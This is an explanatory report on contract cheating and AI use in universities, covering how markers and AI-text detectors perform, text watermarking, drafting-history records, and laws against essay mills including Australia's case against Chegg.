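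Turnitin funded a trial of an early version of its program Authorship Investigate. Twenty-four experienced markers judged bundles of 20 assignments, six of them bought, then read the program's reports and could change their minds. The detection rate rose from 48% to 59%, with no significant change in false positives. The gain is useful but modest, and some of it may have come from looking at each assignment twice. One of the researchers worked for Turnitin, though the company had agreed beforehand that the results would be published regardless.

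Document metadata can be more direct evidence. A word-processor file may record who created it, when, and how long they spent editing it, and some of the files Lines bought named someone other than the supposed student. But a different name isn't proof of cheating, because the student may have borrowed a parent's laptop. Checking metadata also mainly catches careless students, since pasting the text into a new file removes the ghost-writer's name.

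Essay mills also check their essays for plagiarism. Many use Turnitin's text-matching software and send customers a report saying that the essay is free of plagiarism, according to *What can essay mills teach us about artificial intelligence?*, published by the British Educational Research Association. Turnitin told the two academics who wrote it that any private company could buy the software. The reports aren't always accurate. Medway and colleagues bought an essay that came with a report giving a similarity index of 6%, but their own check gave 14%. Even an accurate report doesn't show who wrote the essay, so it doesn't help a student whose lecturer questions that.

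Sellers can also use a free report to get people's contact details. Times Higher Education's *We'll write for you, plagiarism-free* (2021) describes a site that offered one to visitors who supplied an email address and phone number. Sharing these details is risky because some sellers blackmail students.

### From suspicion to a finding

Two-thirds of the staff Harper and colleagues surveyed had suspected at least once that a student hadn't written their own assignment, and about 40% of those had suspected it more than five times. Only 56% of the staff with suspicions typically referred such cases to whoever handled misconduct. About 8% ignored the cases, and most of the rest dealt with the student themselves, for instance by giving a warning or a lower mark.

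Among staff who typically didn't refer cases, the main reason was that this kind of cheating is "impossible to prove" (57%). Staff also said that it took too much time (24%) and that senior management didn't support those who pursued it (22%). Only about 7% of academic staff at the eight universities answered the survey, and those who did may care more about cheating than their colleagues, so actual reporting rates could be lower.

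Contract cheating is hard to prove because a bought essay usually has no source document to compare it with. Universities in Britain and Australia generally decide such cases on the balance of probabilities, so cheating must be more likely than not. A marker's suspicion may not meet even that standard. In an experiment where 30% of the work was bought, markers' flags were correct 59% of the time before the workshop. They would be correct much less often in a course where few students buy work. The penalties are another reason for caution. In 2024, Deakin University proved 2,601 breaches of all kinds, and 384 of them led to permanent exclusion, although some students had more than one breach.

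Investigators look for evidence beyond the text. They can ask the student to explain the argument, or check drafts and file records. An admission is the best evidence, and UNSW encourages students to come forward before a full investigation by offering a possible lesser penalty. Occasionally the seller provides the evidence. Sweeney (2023), in *Who wrote this?*, recalls a ghost-writer who complained to the University of York about an unpaid bill and enclosed the invoice, the essay, the assignment brief and the module handbook.

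Cases that staff do refer often succeed. Of the staff who knew the outcomes of their referrals, about half said that 90% or more were upheld. This probably doesn't mean that contract cheating is easy to prove, since staff may drop the cases they think they can't win.

Sweeney's own course shows how hard it is to interpret suspicions. One reason he suspected essay mills was that students cited works unrelated to the course, so from 2020 he required them to use sources from the reading list or from official bodies. In 2020 and 2021 he suspected no more than 10 to 15 of about 180 essays each year, fewer than before, and in 2022 he suspected fewer still. He thinks the rule deterred students from buying essays. It may have, but ghost-writers could also learn from the rule which sources to cite, so it may have removed one of his clues.

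### How many buyers did universities catch?

UNSW proved 232 cases of contract cheating in 2023, when it had about 69,400 students. Surveys suggest that roughly 1% to 8% of Australian students had ever paid for work and submitted it. The table compares these figures on the assumption that a third of the students who had ever bought work did so in 2023.

| Students who had ever bought work | Buyers in 2023 | Largest share that 232 cases could represent |
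|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 230 | All of them |
| 2% | About 460 | Half |
| 4% | About 925 | A quarter |
| 8% | About 1,850 | An eighth |

These shares are upper limits, because one student can account for several cases and some cases involved older work or unpaid help. The first row is very hard to believe, because it would require UNSW to catch every buyer, when markers miss a lot of bought work and many don't report what they suspect. The number of proven cases is therefore a reason to think the lowest survey figures are too low, at least for UNSW.

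Deakin University provides a better test, because it started looking much harder. Its 232 contract cheating cases in 2021 equalled 0.36% of its course enrolments. By 2024 the figure was 2.0%, or 1.3% excluding cases involving AI. Deakin credits the increase to detection technology that it runs across the university after each study period. If students bought as much work in 2021 as in 2024, Deakin missed at least seven in ten of the 2021 cases that its later methods would have found. The share it missed may be lower, because Deakin gives priority to old cases involving students about to graduate, so some of the 2024 cases must belong to earlier years.

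### What carries over to AI

Lack of warning shouldn't be much of a problem with AI, since most lecturers must now know that students use it. They are more likely to suspect too many honest students, especially without training.

Many of the clues to bought work are weaker with AI. An essay mill's writer often hadn't seen the course, but a student can give a chatbot the lecture slides, reading list and marking criteria. The file will also have the student's own name on it. Authorship comparison may still catch a sudden change of style, but a student who has used AI since the first assignment has no earlier style of their own to compare. A student can also ask a model to imitate their old essays. The comparison works best when the university has a sample that the student wrote under supervision.

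Invented references are one good clue that a student used AI. A panel can check whether a source exists, and if it doesn't, the student has submitted false material no matter who wrote the essay. All 246 cases of falsified, fabricated or misrepresented data that Deakin University proved in 2024 involved generative AI. Invented references should become rarer as models get better at finding and citing real sources.

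Tasks without prose give markers even less evidence of cheating. In a multiple-choice test, a ticked box looks the same whether the answer came from the student, a friend or a chatbot. Harper, Bretag and Rundle (2021), in *Detecting contract cheating*, compared the tasks in which students admitted to cheating with those in which staff caught it. Students reported cheating in multiple-choice tests at more than twice the rate at which staff caught it, according to Times Higher Education's *Cheats ‘exploiting false sense of security’ in exams*.

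Almost everything that makes bought work hard to prove also applies to AI use, and AI adds further difficulties. There is no seller to complain about an unpaid bill, and usually no payment to trace. A panel that is sure a student used AI may still have to decide whether the rules allowed that particular use. Investigators can't rely on AI detectors alone either. The University of Sydney tells students that a detector's score would not be the only evidence in a case. UNSW proved all 166 AI cases that its schools referred in 2023, but the schools may have referred only the clearest ones.

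The time needed for each case could become the biggest obstacle. A university that struggled to investigate a few hundred bought assignments would find it much harder to interview thousands of students about AI. With AI, as with essay mills, interviews also have the weakness of testing whether a student understands the work rather than who wrote it. A student who has studied a generated essay carefully may do well, and an honest student may do badly because they are nervous or speaking in a second language.

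## Can AI-written work be detected well enough to act on?

In the summer of 2023, markers at the University of Reading, in England, graded 63 exam submissions written by a chatbot and raised concerns about four of them. Software can now detect unaltered AI text far more reliably. Universities nevertheless spent much of 2026 switching it off, and only some of their reasons concern accuracy.

### The Reading test

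In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) chose five psychology modules with take-home exams in which students could use the internet but not AI. The university set up accounts for 33 invented students, and the researchers used them to submit answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, until AI work made up about 5% of each module. Each exam required either four short answers of up to 200 words or a 1,500-word essay. The researchers used one standard prompt for each type and submitted the output unedited apart from a little formatting. The markers, academics and trained PhD students, didn't know about the experiment.

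The marker mentioned AI in only two of the four cases, and none of the 17 essays raised concern. With so few submissions, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%, and even 15% would be poor. The AI answers scored about half a degree class higher than the real students' on average, although the three essays on the only final-year module did badly.

Nearly all of these markers knew that students might use AI, and their department had told them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true or cited irrelevant references. Markers evidently detect much less cheating when they are only generally aware of it than when they are directly asked to look for it, as they were in the Australian experiments, where they flagged about 60% of bought work. Scarfe and colleagues couldn't measure a false positive rate, because they had no way of knowing which real students had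 used AI.

The closest thing to a replication is a study of university admissions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each from applicants to an American master's programme. Half of the essays were AI-written according to a detector, and the officers rated how likely each one was to be AI-written. Of the essays they rated as probably AI-written, 68% were. Of those they rated as probably human, 70% were. These percentages imply that the officers flagged about seven in ten of the AI essays and a third of the human ones. That false alarm rate is far too high for a misconduct case.

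Suspicion can hurt an applicant even when nobody makes an accusation. The officers gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, and this held after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and for whether AI had actually written the essay. A human writer whose style reminds a reader of a chatbot may therefore get a lower mark without ever learning of the suspicion.

### How the software decides

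An AI detector scores a piece of writing and flags it if the score passes a cut-off. A higher cut-off wrongly flags fewer honest writers but misses more AI text. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes three ways of producing the score.

The oldest way is to measure how predictable the words are. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so a detector can run an essay through a model and see how probable each word was. One common measure is perplexity:

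perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8. If the third word is more surprising, with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 7.5. AI text tends to score low because models mostly produce likely words, but so does human writing that relies on common words and stock phrases.

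A second approach also uses a model's probabilities but compares them with something else, such as the probabilities from another model, so that a passage that is predictable only because of its subject looks less suspicious. The third approach is to train a program on large collections of human and AI writing and let it find the differences itself. Pangram, the detector that has done best in most of the recent tests, works this way. Its developers also look for human texts that it mistakes for AI writing and retrain it on those.

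Claims about whether "AI detectors" work mean little unless they name the detector, because results depend heavily on the method. Park and colleagues ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, all written by people in a second language. Four detectors based on word statistics each flagged at least 99.8% of these human texts as AI-written, while one that compares two models flagged almost none.

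### What recent tests found

Early AI detectors deserved their bad reputation. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023, and Scarfe and colleagues note that it had caught only 26% of AI text. A much-cited 2023 study of 14 tools found them "neither accurate nor reliable", according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception.

Three newer tests had different results. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by established writers and 297 by newer AI models. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used the abstracts of published papers. The table shows their results for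 undisguised AI text.

| Detector | Test | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Jabarian and Imas | 0% | 1–3% |
| Pangram | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% |
| Pangram | Karr and colleagues | 0% | 3% |
| GPTZero | Jabarian and Imas | 0.7% | 0.3–3% |
| GPTZero | Epoch AI | 0% | 1% |
| GPTZero | Karr and colleagues | 0% | 15–16% |
| Originality.ai | Jabarian and Imas | 0.1% | 3–37% |
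| Originality.ai | Epoch AI | 4% | 0.3% |

In a smaller test, Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University, gave Turnitin's AI detector 81 essays, and it flagged none of the fully human-written ones (Times Higher Education, *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, 2026).

These results are good enough that "detectors don't work" is no longer a fair summary. But a zero in the table doesn't mean the true false positive rate is zero. A program that makes no mistakes on 495 passages could still have a rate of about 0.6%. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, gives Pangram's own figure as roughly 1 in 10,000. Confirming that would take tens of thousands of human texts.

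Very little of the human text came from students, either. The admissions essays are closer to coursework. Before ChatGPT, when practically every essay must have been written by a human, GPTZero flagged 0.8% of applicants and Pangram flagged 0.3%, although each applicant had submitted at least five essays. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access to its software, but the check is hard to fault because the essays predate the AI writing that the software looks for.

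The same method can't be used for essays written now. When Karr and colleagues ran Pangram on abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Either theologians use AI much more than chemists do or Pangram makes more mistakes on theology, and nobody can tell which without knowing how the abstracts were written. Students who read chatbots' prose every day may also start to write like them, and tests on old text wouldn't detect that.

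The leading programs also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* compared two of them on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI. GPTZero gave a different verdict on 118, usually calling an article human when Pangram had called it AI. At least one program was wrong each time. (Two authors of that 2025 newspaper analysis also wrote Pangram's technical report.)

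### Writers using a second language

The best-known charge against detectors is that they discriminate against people writing in a second language. It comes from a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays, written by Chinese students according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. People still quote that figure as if it described current software, as *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) did in November.

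Newer evidence is more reassuring about the commercial products. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or among applicants who had submitted English-test scores. Turnitin reported that the gap in its own false positive rates appeared only in texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Turnitin was assessing its own product, but short texts are harder for every detector.

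Park and colleagues' results show that some free detectors still perform very badly on this kind of writing. They also compared each manuscript with a version that a professional editor had corrected. The corrections lowered one program's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, although both versions had the same authors and ideas. The three researchers tested no commercial detectors, and one of them works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

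A lecturer who pastes an international student's essay into the first free detector they find could therefore repeat the 2023 result. With the better products, the greater risk for second-language writers probably comes from having more reason to ask AI to improve their English.

### Polishing and disguise

Detectors respond to wording, whereas rules about cheating mostly concern who did the work. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of 642 human abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions of older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% respectively. Karr and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for honest editing, but the match is somewhat loose, because the prompt let the model rewrite freely and asked it to sound more human. A student who uses AI only to fix commas is presumably less likely to be flagged.

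Results for polished text also vary widely between programs. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on academics' reviews of each other's papers. GPTZero was stricter than Pangram here, classing only 10.5% of the AI-polished human reviews as human, while Pangram classed 74.7% that way. In the Turnitin test, Turnitin often overstated the AI share of essays that were 15% to 40% AI-written, and consistently understated it for essays that were 70% or more. A university that allows polishing but forbids ghost-writing can't rely on any of these scores to tell the two apart.

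Students can hide AI use in several ways, such as asking a model to imitate their own writing. Epoch AI gave models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The three detectors it tested missed 10% to 18% of these imitations overall, and about a quarter or more of those of scientific writing.

In 2025, Jabarian and Imas ran AI-written passages through a humanizer program. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. In 2026, Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, and both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI-written abstracts. The newer humanizer may be better, but the abstracts were also short, at about 180 words before rewriting, which makes detection harder. Jabarian and Imas had warned that their results wouldn't last, since detectors and the tools used to evade them keep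 changing in response to each other.

A humanized essay might still lose marks. In Karr and colleagues' sample, the rewritten abstracts were about a quarter longer and used fewer academic words. The researchers didn't check whether the rewriting preserved the scientific content.

### A thousand essays

If b is the share of essays that involve cheating, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

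share of accusations that are correct = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this to 1,000 essays. It uses a detection rate of 80% because it assumes some students disguise their use of AI. A false positive rate of 1% is the ceiling Turnitin says it tests for, and 0.1% is plausible for the best current detectors on long, unedited text.

| Essays that involve cheating | False positive rate | True accusations | False accusations | Accusations that are false |
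|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 19% |
| 50 (5%) | 0.1% | 40 | 0.95 | 2% |
| 300 (30%) | 1% | 240 | 7 | 3% |
| 300 (30%) | 0.1% | 240 | 0.7 | 0.3% |

On these numbers, a flag alone would make it more likely than not that a student had cheated, even in the first row, where four accusations in five are correct. The low base rate that makes it so risky to accuse students of buying essays is therefore less of an obstacle with AI. Among Isley and colleagues' applicants in 2025, 56% submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-written, although the programme forbade it.

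The calculation changes, however, if all the cheats use a humanizer as effective as the one Karr and colleagues tested, which cuts the detection rate to 4%. With 50 cheats and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector now flags two cheats and nine or ten honest students. It flags the same number of honest students as before, but more than four in five accusations are false because it misses almost all the cheats.

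Permitted editing makes a detector's flags even less reliable as evidence of cheating. Imagine a course that lets students polish their prose with AI. Of 1,000 essays, 50 involve cheating with AI, 300 have had permitted polishing and 650 involve no AI. A detector flags 80% of the cheats, 40% of the polished essays and 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 40 cheats and about 121 students who followed the rules, so if every flag led to an accusation, three-quarters of the accusations would be false. The detector would be right about AI use in 160 of its 161 flags, but a flag would still be poor evidence of cheating.

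Small error rates also add up over a degree. A student who submits 40 essays, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has a 33% chance of at least one. With a 0.1% chance per essay, that falls to 4%. This assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's style once is likely to do it again. Fewer honest students would then get flagged, but some would get flagged repeatedly, and a panel could easily take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

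### Watermarks

A detector has to guess from style. A watermark is a pattern that the AI provider puts into the text on purpose, so that anyone with the right key can look for it later. The best-known scheme, published by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland in 2023, works roughly like this:

1. Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the previous word together determine a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
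2. The program gives every green word a small boost. If "large" and "big" would be equally likely and only "large" is green, its chance might rise from 50% to 73%.
3. The model picks a word as usual, and the process starts again with a new split.
4. To test an essay, someone with the key recreates each split and counts how many words are green.

Ordinary writing should be about half green, since its author knows nothing of the lists. (Models really work with word fragments, but the principle is the same.) The test score measures how far the count exceeds that:

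z = (green words − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

where n is the number of words. If 140 words out of 200 are green, z is 40 ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7, which would happen by luck less than once in ten million unmarked texts. If 14 words out of 20 are green, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.8, and about one unmarked text in 17 would do as well. Short answers therefore can't carry a reliable watermark. Neither can text with little freedom in its wording, such as a calculation or a standard piece of code, because the boost rarely changes the choice when only one word will fit.

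Rewriting weakens the pattern quickly. If a student replaces a random half of the words, only about a quarter of the text still consists of original words that follow their original neighbours, and the green lists still apply only to those words. In the 200-word example, the expected number of green words drops from 140 to about 110, and z falls to 1.4. Translating the text into another language and back, or having a second model rephrase it, can remove nearly all of the pattern.

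Watermarks have a large advantage over detectors because their false positive rate can be calculated mathematically. The rate doesn't depend on whether the essays used for testing resembled the student's, and an unusual writing style doesn't make a false positive more likely. But a watermark can't show whether the lecturer allowed AI, and it will also appear in an essay whose argument is the student's own if a chatbot polished the text.

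A watermark also identifies text only from providers that use it. If one popular chatbot marked its output and its rivals didn't, students who wanted to cheat would switch to a rival. Every major provider would have to watermark its output and give universities a way to test for the mark. Even then, students could download an open model and run it with the watermark turned off.

Google announced in 2024 that it was adding a text watermark, SynthID, to responses in its Gemini chatbot, and it described a trial on nearly 20 million responses. OpenAI said in August 2024 that it had built a text watermark but not released it, partly because the mark was easy to remove with another model and could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Universities would need the largest providers to adopt a common system, and these announcements show that they had not done so at the time.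 The announcements are two years old and don't establish what either company does at the end of 2026.

### Records of the writing process

Another option is for lecturers to check how a document was written, using a word processor or add-on that records when the student typed, deleted and pasted text. In that record, an essay pasted in all at once looks different from one written over three weeks. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism software, wants universities to assess how students develop their work and defend it. Karr and colleagues say any detector flag should come with the drafting history.

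A record like this is most useful to an honest student facing a false accusation, because months of messy drafts are hard to explain if a chatbot wrote the essay. It is weaker as proof of guilt, because some students write by hand first, or draft in one program and paste into another. A student who always works that way would look guilty every time. A complete record can also make a cheater look innocent, since a student can retype an AI essay from another screen.

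Software now does that typing as well. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, describes programs that feed finished text into a document over several hours, with typing mistakes and corrections, so that the history looks real. A clean history never proved honesty, and these programs make it weaker evidence still. They are less help in faking other evidence of a student's work, such as reading notes, an abandoned plan or an early conversation with a tutor. Before a panel could estimate how reliable these histories are, researchers would need to test how often people or programs can tell real ones from faked ones, as they have done with finished text.

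Some companies sell tools both for detecting AI writing and for producing or disguising it. Grammarly, a writing assistant, offers a checker that examines a document's history for signs of AI, but it also generates text and "humanizes" it. GPTZero, an AI detector, can also write a whole paper with citations. Jenny Maxwell, who runs education at Grammarly's parent company, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end". She has an interest in moving teachers away from policing, but the humanizer results support her claim.

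### Why universities switched detectors off

Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February 2026. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), the university explained in a memo that the software had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term and, at a false positive rate of 1%, had probably flagged almost 1,500 of them wrongly. That estimate relies on an assumed error rate, and the true number could be a tenth as large. The memo's stronger point is that a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", because the detector had supplied the only evidence.

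Other American universities had dropped AI detectors earlier or never used them. Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's AI detection in August 2023, and Yale's teaching centre doesn't endorse detectors. In *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*, Chopra (2026) presents the move away from detectors as national. Nine South African universities described their policies to Mashabane (2026) for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*. Some had dropped detectors, one had never used them, and many said that a score can't be conclusive evidence of misconduct.

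Oddly, the universities were dropping detectors just as the best ones became accurate, perhaps partly because the products' reputation dates from 2023. But even an accurate detector's result is hard to contest. With copied work, as Goldbach points out, a university could show a hearing the matching sentence and its publication date, and the student could respond to that evidence. A detector produces a number, and neither the student nor the panel can examine how it got there. A student given a score of 94% has little to say in reply, especially without drafts.

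Many institutions still use detectors. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate*, a press release from July 2026, draws on tens of millions of submissions to its detection tools over seven months. Turnitin says a score should start a conversation between teacher and student. It doesn't report scores below 20%, and it accepts missing some AI text in return for fewer false accusations. Atamhenwan similarly advises treating a score above 60% as one indicator among several.

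The stronger argument for keeping detectors is deterrence. If a university announces that it has stopped checking for AI, students will see little chance of being caught for anything a marker wouldn't notice. The British surveys suggest that fear of an accusation puts many students off using AI. The drawback is that some of them would have used it honestly.

Some organisations have moved towards using detectors for purposes other than catching students who cheat. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened submissions to one of its 2026 tracks with the detector Pangram, which it also checked on another conference's papers from before ChatGPT. It rejected without review the 18% of submissions that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated. That may be a sensible way to protect reviewers' time, since an author whose paper is wrongly rejected can submit it elsewhere. A mistake does more harm in a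 cheating case, where a student wrongly found guilty can lose a degree.

Detectors are easier to justify when the results aren't used to judge individuals. A department could remove the names from last year's essays and run them through a good detector to learn which assignments students most often have AI write. A few false positives would hardly change the answer, and nobody would have to prove anything at a hearing. Isley and colleagues used detectors in much this way, and the admissions office, which had not been screening essays, overhauled its process after seeing the results.

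## Did laws against essay mills work?

Universities can only punish students one at a time, but governments can go after the sellers. California has banned the sale of term papers since 1976, and several countries have passed similar laws since 2011. Prosecutors have hardly used most of them. The exception is Australia, whose regulator has blocked hundreds of websites and won a penalty against Chegg. Even there, nobody has shown that fewer students cheated as a result.

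### Six bans

These laws differ most in what a seller must know or intend to break them. Prosecutors in New Zealand must prove that the seller intended to give a student an unfair advantage, which is hard when essay mills call their products "model answers" and tell customers not to submit them. In Austria, it is enough that the seller could tell from the circumstances what the work was for, so that excuse is harder to use. England came close to strict liability, which means legal responsibility without proof of knowledge or intent. Prosecutors there don't have to show what a seller knew, but the seller has a defence if it didn't know how the student would use the work and couldn't have found out with reasonable diligence.

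| Law | Who is liable | Must intent be proved? | Penalty | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1976 | Anyone who supplies papers for payment | No, if the seller should have known that a student would submit the paper | Court order to stop | Rare |
| New Zealand, 2011 | Anyone who provides or advertises a cheating service | Yes | Fine of up to NZ$10,000 | Police froze the assets of one business's owners in 2014 |
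| Ireland, 2019 | Anyone who does a student's work, sits their exam or advertises such services | – | Up to five years in prison, a €100,000 fine, or both | No known prosecution |
| Australia, 2020 | Anyone, there or abroad, who provides, offers, arranges or advertises a cheating service | Not for the civil penalty | Up to two years in prison, a A$111,000 fine, or both; civil penalties of up to A$555,000 a breach for a company (2021–22 rates) | Website blocking; one company penalised |
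| Austria, 2021 | Anyone who writes or supplies work for another person to submit, paid or not | No, if the purpose was apparent | Fine of up to €25,000, or €60,000 for people who do it as a business | No known case |
| England, 2022 | Commercial sellers and advertisers | No, but the seller can prove it had no way of knowing | Unlimited fine | No known prosecution |

More than a dozen other American states have laws like California's. These laws evidently didn't deter sellers much, since in 2016 a man was still offering on Craigslist to take whole courses for students. New Zealand's maximum fine equals the price of about twenty essays, at the £250 that Medway and colleagues paid for one. The owners of Assignment4U, a Chinese-language essay business there, stood to lose far more when police froze their assets, but the police used a separate law on the proceeds of crime.

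Distance hinders enforcement more than the size of the fine does. An essay mill might be registered in one country, sell to students in another and use writers in Nairobi. A prosecutor in London can charge a foreign company but can't easily make it appear in court or pay. Prosecution therefore works best against sellers with a local office or a reputation to protect, and many essay mills have neither.

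### What Australia added

Australia paid a regulator to look for companies selling cheating services. In 2014, after journalists exposed an essay business based in Sydney that year, a minister ordered the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA) to monitor the trade. Parliament made commercial cheating services a crime in 2020, with maximum penalties of two years in prison and a A$111,000 fine, according to SBS's *Academic cheating crackdown*. By 2022 TEQSA had a list of more than 2,333 suspected sites, 579 of them aimed at students in Australia, according to Information Age's *Australians blocked from cheating sites*. Education Career's *TEQSA set on pro cheaters* reported that the agency's integrity unit received A$3.9 million a year.

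The law also let TEQSA get sellers' websites blocked without catching the sellers. At first this required a court order. In July 2021 TEQSA asked the Federal Court to make 51 internet and phone companies block a site called Assignmenthelp4you.com, and it won, according to AACRAO's *Australia TEQSA successful in Federal Court action* (2022). Because going to court over hundreds of sites would have been slow, TEQSA agreed a quicker procedure with the Communications Alliance, an industry body, and in August 2022 it blocked 40 sites at once. Together, those sites had about 450,000 visits a month from Australia, according to TEQSA.

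According to TEQSA's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the agency had blocked 475 sites by June 2025, 110 of them in the previous twelve months, and removed 1,020 advertisements from social media. These totals measure the regulator's work, but they don't show how many sellers stopped trading, because essay mills often ran a dozen or more domains each and can register a new one for a few dollars. Students can also get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

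Anyone who tries to open a blocked site is supposed to land on a TEQSA warning page, which had about 49,000 visits in 2024–25. The first 40 sites blocked used to get that many in a little over three days. Most of their old visitors have evidently stopped trying those addresses. Some may have given up buying work, but others may have learned a seller's new address or switched to ChatGPT. The count may also be too low, since some visitors could have seen a browser security error instead of the warning page.

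### The Chegg judgment

TEQSA sued Chegg in October 2024 over Expert Q&A, a service in which experts engaged by Chegg's Indian subsidiary answered subscribers' questions. Australian students paid about A$14 to A$29 a month for a subscription that included it. The Federal Court of Australia gave judgment on 27 March 2026. TEQSA's *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws* describes the case as the first of its kind in the country. Chegg had already admitted three breaches and agreed a penalty with the regulator, so Justice Lenehan only had to decide whether the agreed facts amounted to breaches and whether the penalty was appropriate. The court therefore never heard the arguments that a company fighting the case might have made.

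All three breaches involved assessments at Monash University, in Melbourne:

- **A databases exam, November 2021.** A student uploaded screenshots of the questions during the exam day. An expert answered them the same day, and the student handed in the answers.
- **A programming assignment, January 2022.** A subscriber posted two tasks worth six marks each, and two experts answered them. Another student found the answers on the site and used them.
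- **A civil engineering assignment, May 2022.** An expert wrote out an answer by hand within about a day of the student's request. The student's submission contained identical errors.

In the programming case, Chegg's experts had not dealt with the student who cheated. That didn't help the company, because the regulator doesn't have to prove that a seller provided a service to any particular student.

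Chegg had rules against all of this. Subscribers agreed not to submit its material as their own and saw a reminder of its honour code every time they posted a question. The company trained its experts to look for words such as "exam", "test" or "quiz" and told them not to answer exam questions. Yet the engineering task was clearly marked as an assignment, and the other two showed how many marks the questions were worth. The judge accepted that either the experts had not followed the rules properly or the rules were inadequate.

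Chegg was liable even though there was no evidence that it had broken the law deliberately or that its senior managers had known about the three cases. A company therefore can't rely on an honour code that forbids cheating if its own staff keep answering assessment questions.

The judge also had to decide what "work" means. The Act defines an academic cheating service as providing work to students, or undertaking it for them, where the work is, or could reasonably be regarded as, a substantial part of a task they must do personally. "Work" could mean the effort or the finished answer. Both sides leaned towards effort but thought the choice made no difference in this case. The judge settled on "intellectual labour", partly because people undertake an activity rather than a product. Focusing on the product could also lead to "arid disputes" about what a seller had produced. Chegg would have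 lost on either reading, so another court might not treat the question as settled. The definition could matter a great deal when software writes the answer.

Another difficulty was that Chegg had not written the answers itself. The court accepted that the experts who wrote them were Chegg's agents, because Chegg directed and trained them and owned the answers, or alternatively that Chegg had arranged for them to provide the service. A website that matches students with freelancers could face the same argument, and its defence would be weaker the more closely it managed the writers.

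The maximum penalty for each breach was 500 penalty units, then worth A$111,000, or five times that for a company, so Chegg's three breaches carried a maximum of A$1,665,000. The court ordered Chegg to pay A$500,000, 30% of the maximum, plus A$150,000 in costs. The judge thought the penalty would "sting" when compared with Chegg's Australian revenue. It was about 15% of that revenue for 2025, but only about 4% for 2022 and roughly 0.1% of the company's worldwide revenue for 2025, at an exchange rate of 65 to 70 US cents.

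Chegg's conduct after the breaches counted partly in its favour. It had not reported them, but it removed the material when Monash asked and identified the accounts involved. In an earlier American shareholder lawsuit, a judge had ruled that the evidence could support a finding that Chegg knew about cheating on Expert Q&A. That case settled without admissions, and the Australian judge gave it little weight.

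Since May 2022 Chegg had added regular honour code reminders for Australian subscribers and experts, updated its training and appointed new academic advisers. The judge had "some doubts" that these measures would work, which seems fair because Chegg already had reminders and training when the breaches happened. The judge also warned that senior managers now knew their procedures had failed and would need to be much more vigilant, which could count against them in any later case.

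The case is good evidence that the law can reach a foreign company, but the judgment came almost four years after the last breach, and Chegg had lost much of its business to AI by then. Chegg was also unusually easy to pursue. It published accounts, answered letters from universities and was willing to settle. An anonymous essay mill might have done none of these things.

### Advertisements and payments

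Advertising platforms are easier for a regulator to find than essay mills. TEQSA has worked with Meta, LinkedIn and the classified-advertising site Gumtree to remove posts. In September 2024, the Global Academic Integrity Network, which represents 40 education regulators, published an open letter asking X, LinkedIn, Google and other platforms to stop essay mills from advertising.

An open letter can't compel anyone, and a platform's own ban may not achieve much either. Google announced a ban on advertisements for essay-writing services in 2007, but Comas-Forgas and colleagues found Spanish sites still advertising on Google in 2024 and 2025. A seller can call itself a tutoring company, and a platform has little reason to look closely at paying customers. Removing advertisements one at a time is also slow for a regulator, because a seller can post another the same afternoon.

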